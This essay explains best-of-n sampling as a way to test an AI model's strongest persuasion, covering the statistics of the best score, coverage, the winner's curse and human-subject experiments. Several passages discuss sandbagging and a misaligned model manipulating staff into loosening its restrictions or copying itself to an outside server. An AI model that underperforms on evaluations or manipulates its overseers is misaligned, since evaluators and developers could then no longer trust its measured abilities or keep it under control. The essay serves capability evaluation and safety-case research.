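# Best-of-n sampling as a test of an AI model's strongest persuasion

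## What the test does and what it is meant to show

Best-of-n sampling gets a strong output from an AI language model by drawing n attempts, scoring each and keeping the one with the highest score. Evaluators can use it to test persuasion. They want to know, ideally before a model is released, how far it could shift what people believe or do, and a typical message from the model may be a poor guide to its most persuasive one.

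An evaluator might pick one policy, such as free bus travel for everyone under 25, and send a model the same instruction 100 times, asking for a 200-word message in favour of it. Because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, the messages differ. One cites figures on youth employment, another describes an apprentice in a village with no station, and many are near-duplicates. The evaluator scores all 100 and reports the highest score as the strongest persuasion the model can manage on this policy.

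An attempt can be a single message, a reply in a conversation, or a whole conversation. Each attempt is drawn from the model's output distribution, which is the probability of each possible output for a given prompt. Drawing more attempts with the same prompt only explores that distribution further, whereas changing the prompt produces a new one.

The scores can come from people or from an automated scorer, called a judge. Some judges are language models instructed to rate the attempts. Others are reward models, which learn from past data to predict a score, in this case how much an attempt will persuade someone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a reward model during live conversations to pick each reply from 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another.

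### Measuring a change of attitude

The true effect of a persuasion attempt is the average change in attitude or behaviour that it would cause in the target population. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate it with experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three, with 76,977 UK adults in total. Each participant received a random political issue, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). For example, if the average is 58 among people who talked with the model and 50 in the control group,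 the estimated effect is 8 pp.

The test needs a control group because people's answers change even without persuasion. Someone who has just written out their reasons for a view may rate it differently the second time. Random assignment spreads this drift evenly across both groups, so comparing them cancels it out, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute it to the model. Adjusting for people's first ratings still makes the estimate more precise.

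The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of simply chatting with a machine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Their control group turned over information cards that already favoured one side, so the results measure the model's effect beyond that of slanted reading material. They also count how many people strengthened or switched their belief and report odds ratios, so readers can't directly compare their figures with results in percentage points.

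Most of these numbers measure persuasion within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2026 attitude studies five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. An evaluator who reports "strongest persuasion" from an immediate rating may be reporting an effect that largely fades.

Experiments of this kind average over thousands of conversations, a new one for each participant, so they measure the model's typical output under a given instruction. That average can be well below what the same technology achieves at its best. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, the mean effect was 9.4 percentage points. They then used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the language model, the prompt, the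 training and the use of personal data. The observed effect in those conversations was 15.9 points. The wording of the instruction alone made a clear difference. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points.

These gaps are differences between settings, so they don't show how much best-of-n sampling can gain. The bus-fare evaluator keeps the model and the prompt fixed, which leaves only the variation among 100 messages from one output distribution. The spread, which is the standard deviation of true effects among a model's attempts, measures that variation. Drawing more messages can find a noticeably better one if the spread is 3 pp, but if it is 0.3 pp, the best message is barely better than the average one however many the evaluator draws, and a better prompt would improve persuasion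 more.

### What a user could obtain, and what the model could do

An evaluator might run the test to learn what a person could get out of the model by sampling several responses and choosing the best, or to learn what the model itself could do in deployment if it stopped holding back. These two aims are easy to confuse because the procedure is the same for both.

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. In Redwood Research's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer describes its purpose as putting an upper bound on what might happen in a deployment. The evaluator names a risk, builds a proxy task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates back to the risk. Best-of-n sampling is part of the elicitation step. Clymer distinguishes two kinds of bound. Human-bounding elicitation limits what a human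 adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding elicitation limits what the model might do because inputs in deployment trigger behaviour that the evaluation did not.

For the human bound, best-of-n sampling directly imitates the threat. A campaign office that wants the most effective message on bus fares would do roughly what the evaluator did, which is to ask many times, compare the drafts and send out the best one. The evaluator is acting as a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and according to the Redwood Research essay, the question is whether the red team is at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Here that depends on how many drafts each side samples, how good its prompts are and how well it scores the drafts. The campaign may well score them better, since it can send drafts to thousands of real voters and count the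 donations. It may also be able to retrain the model, so that its drafts come from a different distribution than the one the evaluator sampled. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, expect that attackers may put in far more effort than a developer's own testers, and would give the testers extra advantages to compensate. A best-of-100 result with a mediocre judge is therefore a weak bound on what a well-funded campaign could achieve, though the evaluator can see what the test lacks and can usually get more of it.

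The best-of-n result bounds the model's behaviour in deployment only if full-effort messages are likely enough in the evaluation that at least one appears among the n attempts. The procedure assumes this but doesn't check it. Suppose the bus-fare model writes dull messages whenever a request looks like a test. All 100 attempts are then dull, number 63 is the least dull of them, and we can't infer from its score what the model would write to a voter. Raising n helps only if the probability of a full-effort message isn't tiny to begin with.

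Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, is the most worrying way for the assumption to fail. The Redwood Research essay also lists an aversion to harmful tasks that survives training, and a habit of imitating what a human would write when the model could do better by other means. Neither requires the model to plan anything. A model that has learned to avoid emotional pressure, for example, will leave it out of all 100 messages, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model can't use it.

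Akbulut and colleagues show that instructions strongly affect what a model writes. In their public policy study, Gemini 3 Pro always had the covert goal of winning the participant over to one side. When the researchers also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and forbade deception, 8.8% did. An evaluator who sampled only under the milder instructions would therefore see fewer of these cues. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they moved on public policy. A change in a model's outputs does not necessarily change how persuasive it is, so evaluators need to measure the effect on people.

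How much sandbagging matters depends on which bound the evaluator wants. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an example argument about cyberattacks, treats sandbagging as less relevant when the argument covers only misuse by people. That seems right as long as the model behaves the same way for the evaluator as for a malicious user. If it holds back from the evaluator but helps the user, the bound on human misuse fails too.

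Shah and colleagues point out that many results about misuse also apply to misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against its developer's intent. If a model cannot cause harm by hacking when a skilled human directs it, it probably cannot do so alone. By the same reasoning, a model whose best messages fail to persuade people when a campaigner uses them would not persuade anyone on its own initiative. But Shah and colleagues also note that a misaligned model has an incentive to hide its abilities during evaluation, and the skilled human's failure is then weaker evidence that the model lacks them.

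### The place of the result in an inability argument

The test result usually has to support a decision about release or internal use. For such decisions, developers and researchers have proposed the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that deploying a system in a given setting keeps risk acceptably low. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) works out a safety case for the threat of a misaligned system inside an AI company manipulating employees into loosening its restrictions or copying it to an outside server. One part of the case can be an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.

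The argument that a model cannot manipulate people has a direct and an indirect version. In the direct version, the model attempts manipulation in settings that resemble deployment, and fails. The indirect version tries to show that the model lacks something manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what other people think. This version is arguably weaker, because it also has to assume that the list of requirements covers every way of manipulating someone. One proposed passing result for the direct version is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. This is a strict standard, requiring about 4,600 independent trials per task even if every manipulation attempt fails. It still leaves some risk, since a system with a 0.1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

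Best-of-n sampling can strengthen the direct version. If the evaluator tries only the highest-scoring attempts on people and those fail too, bad luck in sampling is unlikely to explain the failure. But Dassanayake and colleagues state that the argument also assumes the model is performing to the best of its abilities. Selecting the best attempts doesn't support that assumption if the model held back on all of them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) had already made sufficient elicitation a condition of its argument, and called the science of elicitation "nascent", especially where it has to deal with sandbagging.

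The inability argument probably no longer holds for ordinary political persuasion. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that safety cases for the systems of the time could rely on inability. But in the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems in text conversations moved attitudes an average of 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, with no selection among attempts. A developer could still argue that a model is unable to do something narrower, such as talking a trained engineer into switching off a monitor. Attitude ratings on bus fares are a distant proxy for that ability, and when Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested scenarios in which a model manipulates people towards a misaligned goal.

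Manipulation is also hard to test for. An evaluator can run a piece of code to see whether it breaks into a server, but a manipulative message succeeds only if someone changes their mind or acts. Akbulut and colleagues argue for this reason that benchmarks without people are insufficient and that tests with simulated users are only as good as the simulation. They also found that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of their 24 pairwise comparisons, so the message that works best on one population may not work best on another.

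The other difficulty is that a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Dassanayake and colleagues observe that deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation. A model that sandbags a chemistry test needs some skill at deception as well as chemistry. In a manipulation test, the ability being tested would itself help the model distort the result, so an evaluator should expect a low score from a model with very little of that ability and possibly also from a model with a great deal.

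Any model can write a dull message, but doing so without arousing suspicion takes skill. The Redwood Research essay suggests that evaluators look for scores that fall off the trend set by earlier models. This check is of little help with persuasion, where earlier models' scores are irregular. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that had been through their developers' own training. A GPT-4o release (11.76 pp) beat the apparently much larger GPT-4.5 (10.51 pp) and Grok-3 (9.05 pp). A model that performed a few points below its ability would therefore not stand out.

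## How the number of attempts limits what can be found

The bus-fare evaluator has 100 messages and could draw 900 more. Whether the extra messages are worth drawing depends on how much the messages vary in persuasiveness and how rare the strong ones are. With rough figures for both, the evaluator can estimate how much the extra messages are likely to add.

### The expected gain

In the simplest case, the messages' true effects follow a normal distribution and a perfect scorer reads off each one exactly. The probability that all n messages fall below a given level is the probability that a single message does, raised to the power n. From this we can work out the expected effect of the best message:

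average effect + s × E(n)

Here s is the spread, and E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). E(n) is 0.56 for n = 2, 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of 100 bus-fare messages should therefore beat the average message by 7.5 pp if the spread is 3 pp, but by only 0.75 pp if the spread is 0.3 pp.

The gain grows slowly with n. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives the rate for scores with normal tails. The top score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of log n, so each further unit of gain requires multiplying n again. At a spread of 3 pp, going from 100 messages to about 270 adds one percentage point, and adding another point takes about 800 messages in total. Going from 100 to 1,000 messages adds 2.2 pp.

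These figures assume a normal distribution, and that assumption matters more as n grows. The table gives the expected gain over the average, in multiples of s, for three distributions with the same spread. The uniform distribution has a maximum value, and the exponential has a longer upper tail than the normal.

| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.47 | 1.63 | 2.10 |
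| 20 | 1.57 | 1.87 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

The distribution's shape hardly matters with two attempts, but with 1,000 the gain is nearly four times as large for an exponential distribution as for a uniform one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses a classical theorem to explain why only the upper tail matters at large n. For most distributions, the suitably rescaled maximum approaches one of three standard types: Weibull for tails with an upper limit like the uniform's, Gumbel for normal and exponential tails, and Fréchet for heavier tails, which produce more extreme values. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a matching limit on growth, on the order of the square root of log n for normal-like tails and log n for exponential-like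 ones.

If the control group's attitude ratings average 50 on the 0 to 100 scale, no message can have a true effect above 50 pp. But measured effects are so far below this ceiling that it may make little difference. The best evidence for a normal tail comes from another field. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small language model complete partial answers to competition maths problems 5,000 times each and scored the results with a reward model. The full distributions were often skewed, but the top fifth of the scores fitted a normal tail almost perfectly in the two cases they examined most closely. An evaluator of persuasion would have to check whether effects on people also have a normal tail.

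Real scorers also make mistakes. If r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, the expected gain shrinks to

r × s × E(n)

On average, the winning message's score is E(n) standard deviations above the mean score, but its true effect is only r × E(n) standard deviations above the mean effect. r depends on how many people rate each message, or on how good the judge is. If r is 0.5 and true effects have a standard deviation of 3 pp, the average gain from choosing the best of 100 messages is 3.8 pp, compared with 7.5 pp if r were 1.

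Improving the scorer can increase the expected gain more than enlarging the sample. Ten messages and a scorer with r = 0.5 give an expected gain of 0.77 s, slightly more than the 0.75 s from 100 messages and a scorer with r = 0.3. The formula assumes that r is the same for ordinary messages as for the highest-scoring ones. If the scorer goes wrong mainly on unusual messages, the gain at large n will be smaller than the formula predicts.

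The spread in the formula must be the spread among the attempts the evaluator is choosing between. Messages from one prompt tend to share an argument and a tone, and whatever they share raises or lowers all their effects together. Suppose an evaluator measures a spread of 3 pp across messages from many different prompts, and the effects of any two messages from the same prompt correlate at 0.75. The usable spread within one prompt is then 3 × √(1 − 0.75), or 1.5 pp, which halves the expected gain. Copies also reduce the effective n. If 100 messages are ten distinct messages repeated ten times each, the multiplier is 1.54 instead of 2.51.

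There are also better ways to use a fixed number of attempts, so even a perfectly scored best-of-1,000 is not a ceiling on what someone could get from 1,000 attempts. Li and colleagues sampled several continuations from each of a number of openings, estimated which opening had the most promising upper tail of scores, and used their remaining attempts on that one. They report matching best-of-1,000 with 500 attempts on one set of maths problems, but their totals for that set are inconsistent, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. A campaign office could use the same method with the opening lines of its bus-fare messages.

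### Rare strong attempts

The gain formula works for messages that vary smoothly around an average. But about one message in a thousand might take a quite different approach that works far better. Suppose the ordinary messages have a spread of 3 pp and the rare one is 15 pp above their average. An evaluator who fitted a normal curve to the ordinary messages would expect one that strong only about once in 3.5 million messages.

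For attempts like this, what matters is whether one turns up at all. If each draw has probability p of producing one, the chance of getting at least one in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for pass@k, a standard measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. To be 95% confident of getting at least one strong attempt, an evaluator needs about 3/p attempts. That means 299 attempts if p is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and about 3 million if it is one in a million. The bus-fare evaluator's 100 messages have a 63% chance of including a one-in-a-hundred message, a 9.5% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand message, and a 0.01% chance of including a one-in-a-million message.

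*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a similar condition, that selection reliably returns the single best output only if n exceeds 1/p, where p is that output's probability. With exactly 1/p draws, the chance that the output appears at least once is only about 63%, and the scorer then has to rank it first.

All of this assumes that p stays the same from one draw to the next. A model might keep p low on purpose, and a user might raise it by learning from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues note that their assumption of fresh draws rules out such methods, which include rewriting a prompt after seeing how the model responded. A campaigner who reads the first 20 drafts and asks for more based on a promising idea is no longer drawing from the original output distribution, and may need far fewer than 3/p attempts.

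The same formula can give an upper limit on p after a run of failures. Dassanayake and colleagues use the example threshold of 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance that n independent trials would all fail is 0.999^n. This chance falls to 1% when n = ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9, so the model has to fail 4,603 times in a row. If one trial succeeds, the requirement rises to about 6,600 trials.

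A model can be well below the threshold and still not pass. With a true success rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, it would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,603 trials. The trials are also expensive because they need human participants. If each person takes part once, 16 tasks would need about 73,600 people, nearly as many as Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for all three of their 2025 experiments.

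To support a claim about the model's best-of-100 messages, the trials must also be independent, with a separate set of 100 messages for each one. An evaluator who shows the same winning message to 4,603 people learns very little about the model beyond how well that message works. Giving each trial its own set takes 460,300 messages per task, but the extra messages cost little compared with the participants.

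### What selection cannot add

Best-of-n selection changes how often each output comes up, but it cannot produce a message that the model would never write under the same prompt. An output can be selected only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance that it appears is at most n times its probability on a single draw. With best-of-100, a message with a one-in-a-million chance on a single draw has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being selected.

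A standard measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. For each output, one works out how many times likelier selection makes it, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and then averages over the selected outputs. For best-of-n the result is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

in natural logarithms. This gives 1.57 for n = 12, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Converted back from logarithms, selection makes the outputs it returns typically at most about 5, 37 and 368 times as likely as they were before.

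*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value as earlier papers had assumed. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression keeps growing with n. The expression is accurate when n draws are unlikely to repeat an output word for word, which is probably the case for 200-word messages. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) reaches the same bound by a different proof.

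The divergence also limits how much persuasion selection can add. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites a proof that the gain can rise no faster than the square root of the divergence. For normally distributed effects, the limit is s × √(2 × divergence), or 2.69 s for best-of-100. Best-of-100 with a perfect scorer gains 2.51 s, so no other method could do much better at the same divergence. To gain a lot more, an evaluator has to move the model's outputs further from their original distribution, for example with a new prompt or more training.

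*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the limit that requires only that scores have a maximum, whatever their distribution. This version is too loose to be useful on an attitude scale, because once n reaches 20 it allows gains larger than the whole scale.

How well best-of-n works therefore depends on coverage, which is how much probability the model already gives to strong outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by comparing the model with an imagined ideal writer who produces only high-quality outputs. For each output the writer might produce, they divide the writer's probability by the model's, then average these ratios over the writer's outputs. The average is called the coverage coefficient, and a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the writer produces only the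 top 1% of the model's bus-fare messages, in the same relative proportions as the model, the coefficient is 100, and it rises to a million if the writer produces only the top one in a million.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get close to the ideal writer if the scorer is good and n exceeds the coefficient by a modest factor. This agrees with the 3/p rule, since the number of attempts has to grow in proportion to how rare the outputs are.

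When the scorer is imperfect, their bound has another term for the loss from scoring errors, and this term grows with the square root of n. A larger sample is more likely to include a strong message, but also more likely to include a weak one that the scorer badly overrates. They construct cases in which raising n makes the selected output worse, and point out that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins. They also show that no method of choosing among samples, however much computing power it uses, can be sure of getting closer to the ideal writer than a limit set by the coverage and the scorer's error.

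Best-of-n can match this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, if n is well chosen and the model meets a stricter coverage condition based on the largest of the ratios instead of their average. A single output that the ideal writer favours and the model almost never produces makes the largest ratio very large. This seems likely in persuasion, where the strongest message may use an approach that the model rarely takes.

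*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed. It also finds that coverage can get worse during training even while the model fits its training data better overall. A newer version of a model might therefore do worse on a best-of-n persuasion test because it writes strong messages less often, although it could still write them under another prompt.

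An evaluator can't calculate the coverage of the strongest messages without knowing what they look like and how often the model writes them. The evaluator can only put an upper limit on how common they are. If none of the 100 bus-fare messages is striking, the evaluator can be 95% confident that striking ones make up less than 3% of the model's output under that prompt, but they may be more common under a different one.

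### Estimating the curve and extending it

An evaluator who has scored 1,000 messages can calculate how well the best of k randomly chosen messages from that set would score on average, without running a new experiment for each k. Plotting this average for every k gives a best-of-k curve, which shows whether further attempts are still raising the best score much.

Kazdan and colleagues describe a standard estimator for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a message led to a donation. It is the share of all possible sets of k attempts drawn from the pool that contain at least one success. If five of 1,000 messages succeeded, a random sample of 100 messages would include at least one success 41% of the time.

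For graded scores, the evaluator ranks the messages and weights each score by the chance that it would be the highest in a random group of k. With a pool of 100 and k = 10, the top message gets a weight of 10% and the second 9.1%. With k = 100, the top message gets all the weight. The right-hand end of the curve therefore depends on a single message and could look quite different with another pool, so it is safer to draw a pool several times larger than the largest k reported. If the scores contain measurement error, the curve tends to overstate the true effect of the winning message at each k.

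This method can't estimate results for more attempts than the pool contains. Estimating the best of 100,000 attempts from 1,000 requires an assumption about the unseen attempts. A common assumption is that the curve follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues identify several problems with fitting such a line. The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much less certain than others. The curve may also not be a power law, or may become one only at values of k that the evaluator hasn't reached.

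A persuasion test covering many policies could run into the last of these problems. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of succeeding on half of the policies and a 0.01% chance on the other half. The evaluator gets at least one success on 48% of policies with 30 attempts per policy and on 55% with 1,000, so the curve seems to be levelling off, but it reaches 82% with 10,000. The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the harder policies. Kazdan and colleagues get better predictions by estimating how success rates vary across problems and making more attempts at the hardest ones.

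An evaluator who cares about the highest score can model the upper tail of the scores directly. Li and colleagues take the top-scoring tenth of a pool of messages, fit a normal tail to it, and use the expected maximum of a normal sample to predict the best score for a larger n. If the tail is normal, the error shrinks as the pool grows and rises only slowly with n. But with a pool of 100 messages, the prediction uses only ten scores.

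Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested a similar idea at a larger scale. They wanted to use a small test, in which no request got a model to produce harmful content, to predict whether any would among a much larger number of requests. For each request in the test, they estimated the probability of a harmful output, even when it was tiny. They then transformed these probabilities so that the highest values would fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, provided the upper tail is of the Gumbel type. They fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it to the larger number of requests.

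Misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For safety, underestimating is the worse mistake. In the main misuse tests, this method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just those with the highest probabilities. Accuracy within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but it is little help in determining whether a best message would move people by 8 pp or by 10.

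The forecasts also depend on the later requests coming from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study people who adapt their requests to the model's answers, and they extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude. They calculated most of their probabilities directly from the model, with almost no measurement error. Measurements of effects on people are much noisier, so the ten highest-scoring messages in a persuasion study will include several that scored high by chance, and a line fitted to them will give forecasts that are too high.

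Extrapolation is reasonable when the new attempts use the same prompt and settings, the scores are precise, and the pool is large enough for its highest scores to show the shape of the tail. An evaluator can partly check this with the existing 1,000 messages by fitting the tail to a random 100 and predicting the highest score in the full set. If the predictions are accurate over repeated splits, extending the curve from 1,000 to 10,000 seems defensible, but extending it to a million would rely on a part of the tail the evaluator has never tested.

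The check can still miss a separate group of very rare, very strong messages. If one in 10,000 bus-fare messages belongs to such a group, a pool of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. The fitted tail would then look just as good as if the group did not exist.

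## Scoring attempts with people: cost, noise and the winner's curse

An experiment on people measures a message's effect, whereas any other scorer must predict it. Such predictions often fail. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on over 500,000 people during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Research assistants coded each ad for features that academics and campaign professionals expect to matter, such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. In 39 comparisons across types of election, only one feature had a consistent and statistically significant link with an ad's effect. "Pushier" ads raised a candidate's favourability more in both groups of 2020 races, but had no consistent link with vote choice.

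An experiment on people still measures something narrower than influence in the world. Participants watch the whole ad and answer questions straight afterwards. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts the ratio of survey effects to field effects at roughly 100 to 1. This gap doesn't change how messages rank if all the effects shrink in proportion, but Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test of that assumption. There is also some evidence that attitudes can be the wrong thing to score. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in their own 2026 donation study they measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. An evaluator worried about donations should probably do the same.

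### What a small group of readers can tell

People's ratings change for many reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose the bus-fare messages have a spread of 1 pp, and readers' final ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for their first ratings. If m people read a message, the standard error of its average score (the typical size of the chance error) is 20/√m. With 25 readers that is 4 pp, four times the spread.

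The scores of 100 such messages have a standard deviation of √(1² + 4²), or 4.12 pp. The gain formula multiplies this by 2.51, so the evaluator should expect the winner to score about 10.3 pp above the average message. But the correlation between scores and true effects is only 1/4.12, or 0.24, so the winner's true effect is about 0.6 pp above average. Even after using 2,500 people, the evaluator would report a lead about 17 times too large.

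With 400 readers per message, the standard error falls to 1 pp. The winner then appears to be 3.5 pp above average but is actually 1.8 pp above. This takes 40,000 people, and the 1.8 pp gain is still less than the 2.5 pp that a perfect scorer would find.

The 20-point figure is an assumption, though published results suggest it is about right. In their 2026 attitude experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of elite debaters from 1,030 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. Given the size of their control group, that implies individual variation of roughly 18 to 21 points. The calculation is rough because many participants took part more than once.

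The campaign ads give direct evidence of the spread, because Hewitt and colleagues separated real differences between ads from sampling error, using the same kind of 0 to 100 scale. On vote choice, the spread was 1.4 percentage points in 2018 (the article's text has 1.5, which the errata correct), 0.5 in the 2020 races below presidential level, and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. On favourability, it was 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4. Most of these figures fell a little when they compared only ads from the same experiment, which is closer to an evaluator's choice among messages on one policy. They also cite a comparison of 22 messages promoting flu vaccination, all of which worked, with effects between 1 and 3 percentage points.

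A spread of 1 pp is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the spread among AI-written messages could be larger or smaller. The spread among the ads was about half their average effect. If that ratio held for 200-word messages from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved people by around 7 pp in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the spread would be about 3.5 pp. But it could also be less than 1 pp, because messages from a single prompt tend to resemble one another, while the ads came from 51 campaigns.

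The difference greatly affects the cost of the test. At a spread of 3 pp, 25 readers per message would be enough to find a winner that is truly 4.5 pp above average. Hewitt and colleagues estimated a spread of 0.34 pp for presidential ads, in experiments that averaged 717 viewers per ad. At that spread, even 717 viewers would leave more than 80% of the variance in scores to chance if individual ratings vary by 20 points.

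### Dividing a fixed number of participants

An evaluator with 10,000 participants has to choose between testing more messages and testing each one on more people. The table shows the expected result for different choices, again with a spread of 1 pp and individual variation of 20 points. Both leads are measured against the average message. The figures leave out the control group, which the evaluator needs to estimate a message's effect but not to rank messages.

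| Messages tested | Readers per message | Winner's apparent lead (pp) | Winner's true lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 500 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 400 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 50 | 8.2 | 0.9 |

The true lead peaks at about 1.4 pp with 20 to 25 messages. Testing 100 gives about the same true lead as testing five, because the extra noise cancels out the extra choice. The apparent lead keeps growing as more messages are tested, so an evaluator who judged the test by its highest score would conclude that 200 messages work far better than 20, even though the winner from 200 is weaker.

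The best number of messages to test depends on the spread. With the 2018 ads' spread of 1.4 pp, dividing 10,000 participants among about 35 messages works best and gives a true lead of 2.3 pp. With the presidential ads' spread, the best number is about eight, and the true lead is only 0.25 pp.

A campaign may be able to afford a much larger test than the evaluator's. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, and found it worthwhile to spend 10% to 13% of the budget on testing ads. Their simulations assume that each ad costs $15,000 to produce, whereas a model can write another message for almost nothing. If a large campaign spent $500,000 on participants alone, at the simulations' price of $2.50 per person, it could recruit 200,000 people. Its best message would have a true lead of about 2.3 pp at a spread of 1 pp, compared with 1.4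 pp for the evaluator with 10,000 people. Twenty times as many participants would add less than one percentage point, so the evaluator's smaller test is less misleading about such a campaign than the difference in budgets suggests.

### Why the winning score is too high

The gap between the two leads in the table is the winner's curse. A message can come first because it is good or because its readers happened to rate the policy highly, and usually both contribute. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice.

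Their simplest example has three equally good options, each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because a clearly better option usually wins without luck. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction, the average overestimate is 0.54 if the true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 if they are two apart and 0.07 if they are three apart. The strongest bus-fare messages are probably much closer together than in these examples. With a spread of 1 pp, most differ by a small fraction of the 4 pp standard error that comes with 25 readers.

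When each message has the same number of readers and nothing else distinguishes them, the one with the highest score is still the best choice. But the naive estimate of its value is too optimistic, as Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out, so an evaluator can choose the right message and still overstate how persuasive it is.

Gelman is mainly concerned with what happens when someone makes many such choices and averages the results, as an evaluator might in a test covering 50 policies. If the evaluator tests 100 messages on each policy, with 25 readers per message, the winning score is about 9.7 pp too high on a typical policy. The average of the 50 winning scores is also about 9.7 pp too high, because nearly all of them are overestimates, but its margin of error is small enough to make it look trustworthy.

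Estimates near the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low, just as those near the top tend to be too high. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) gives corrections for every position in a ranking. If an evaluator compares the ten highest-scoring messages with the ten lowest to learn what makes a message persuasive, the difference in scores will be partly due to chance.

### Retesting the winner

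The simplest remedy is to choose a winner, discard its score, and test the message on new people. Half of them read the winner and half go into a control group. None of these people helped to choose the message, so the luck that made it win doesn't carry over, and the new estimate is unbiased.

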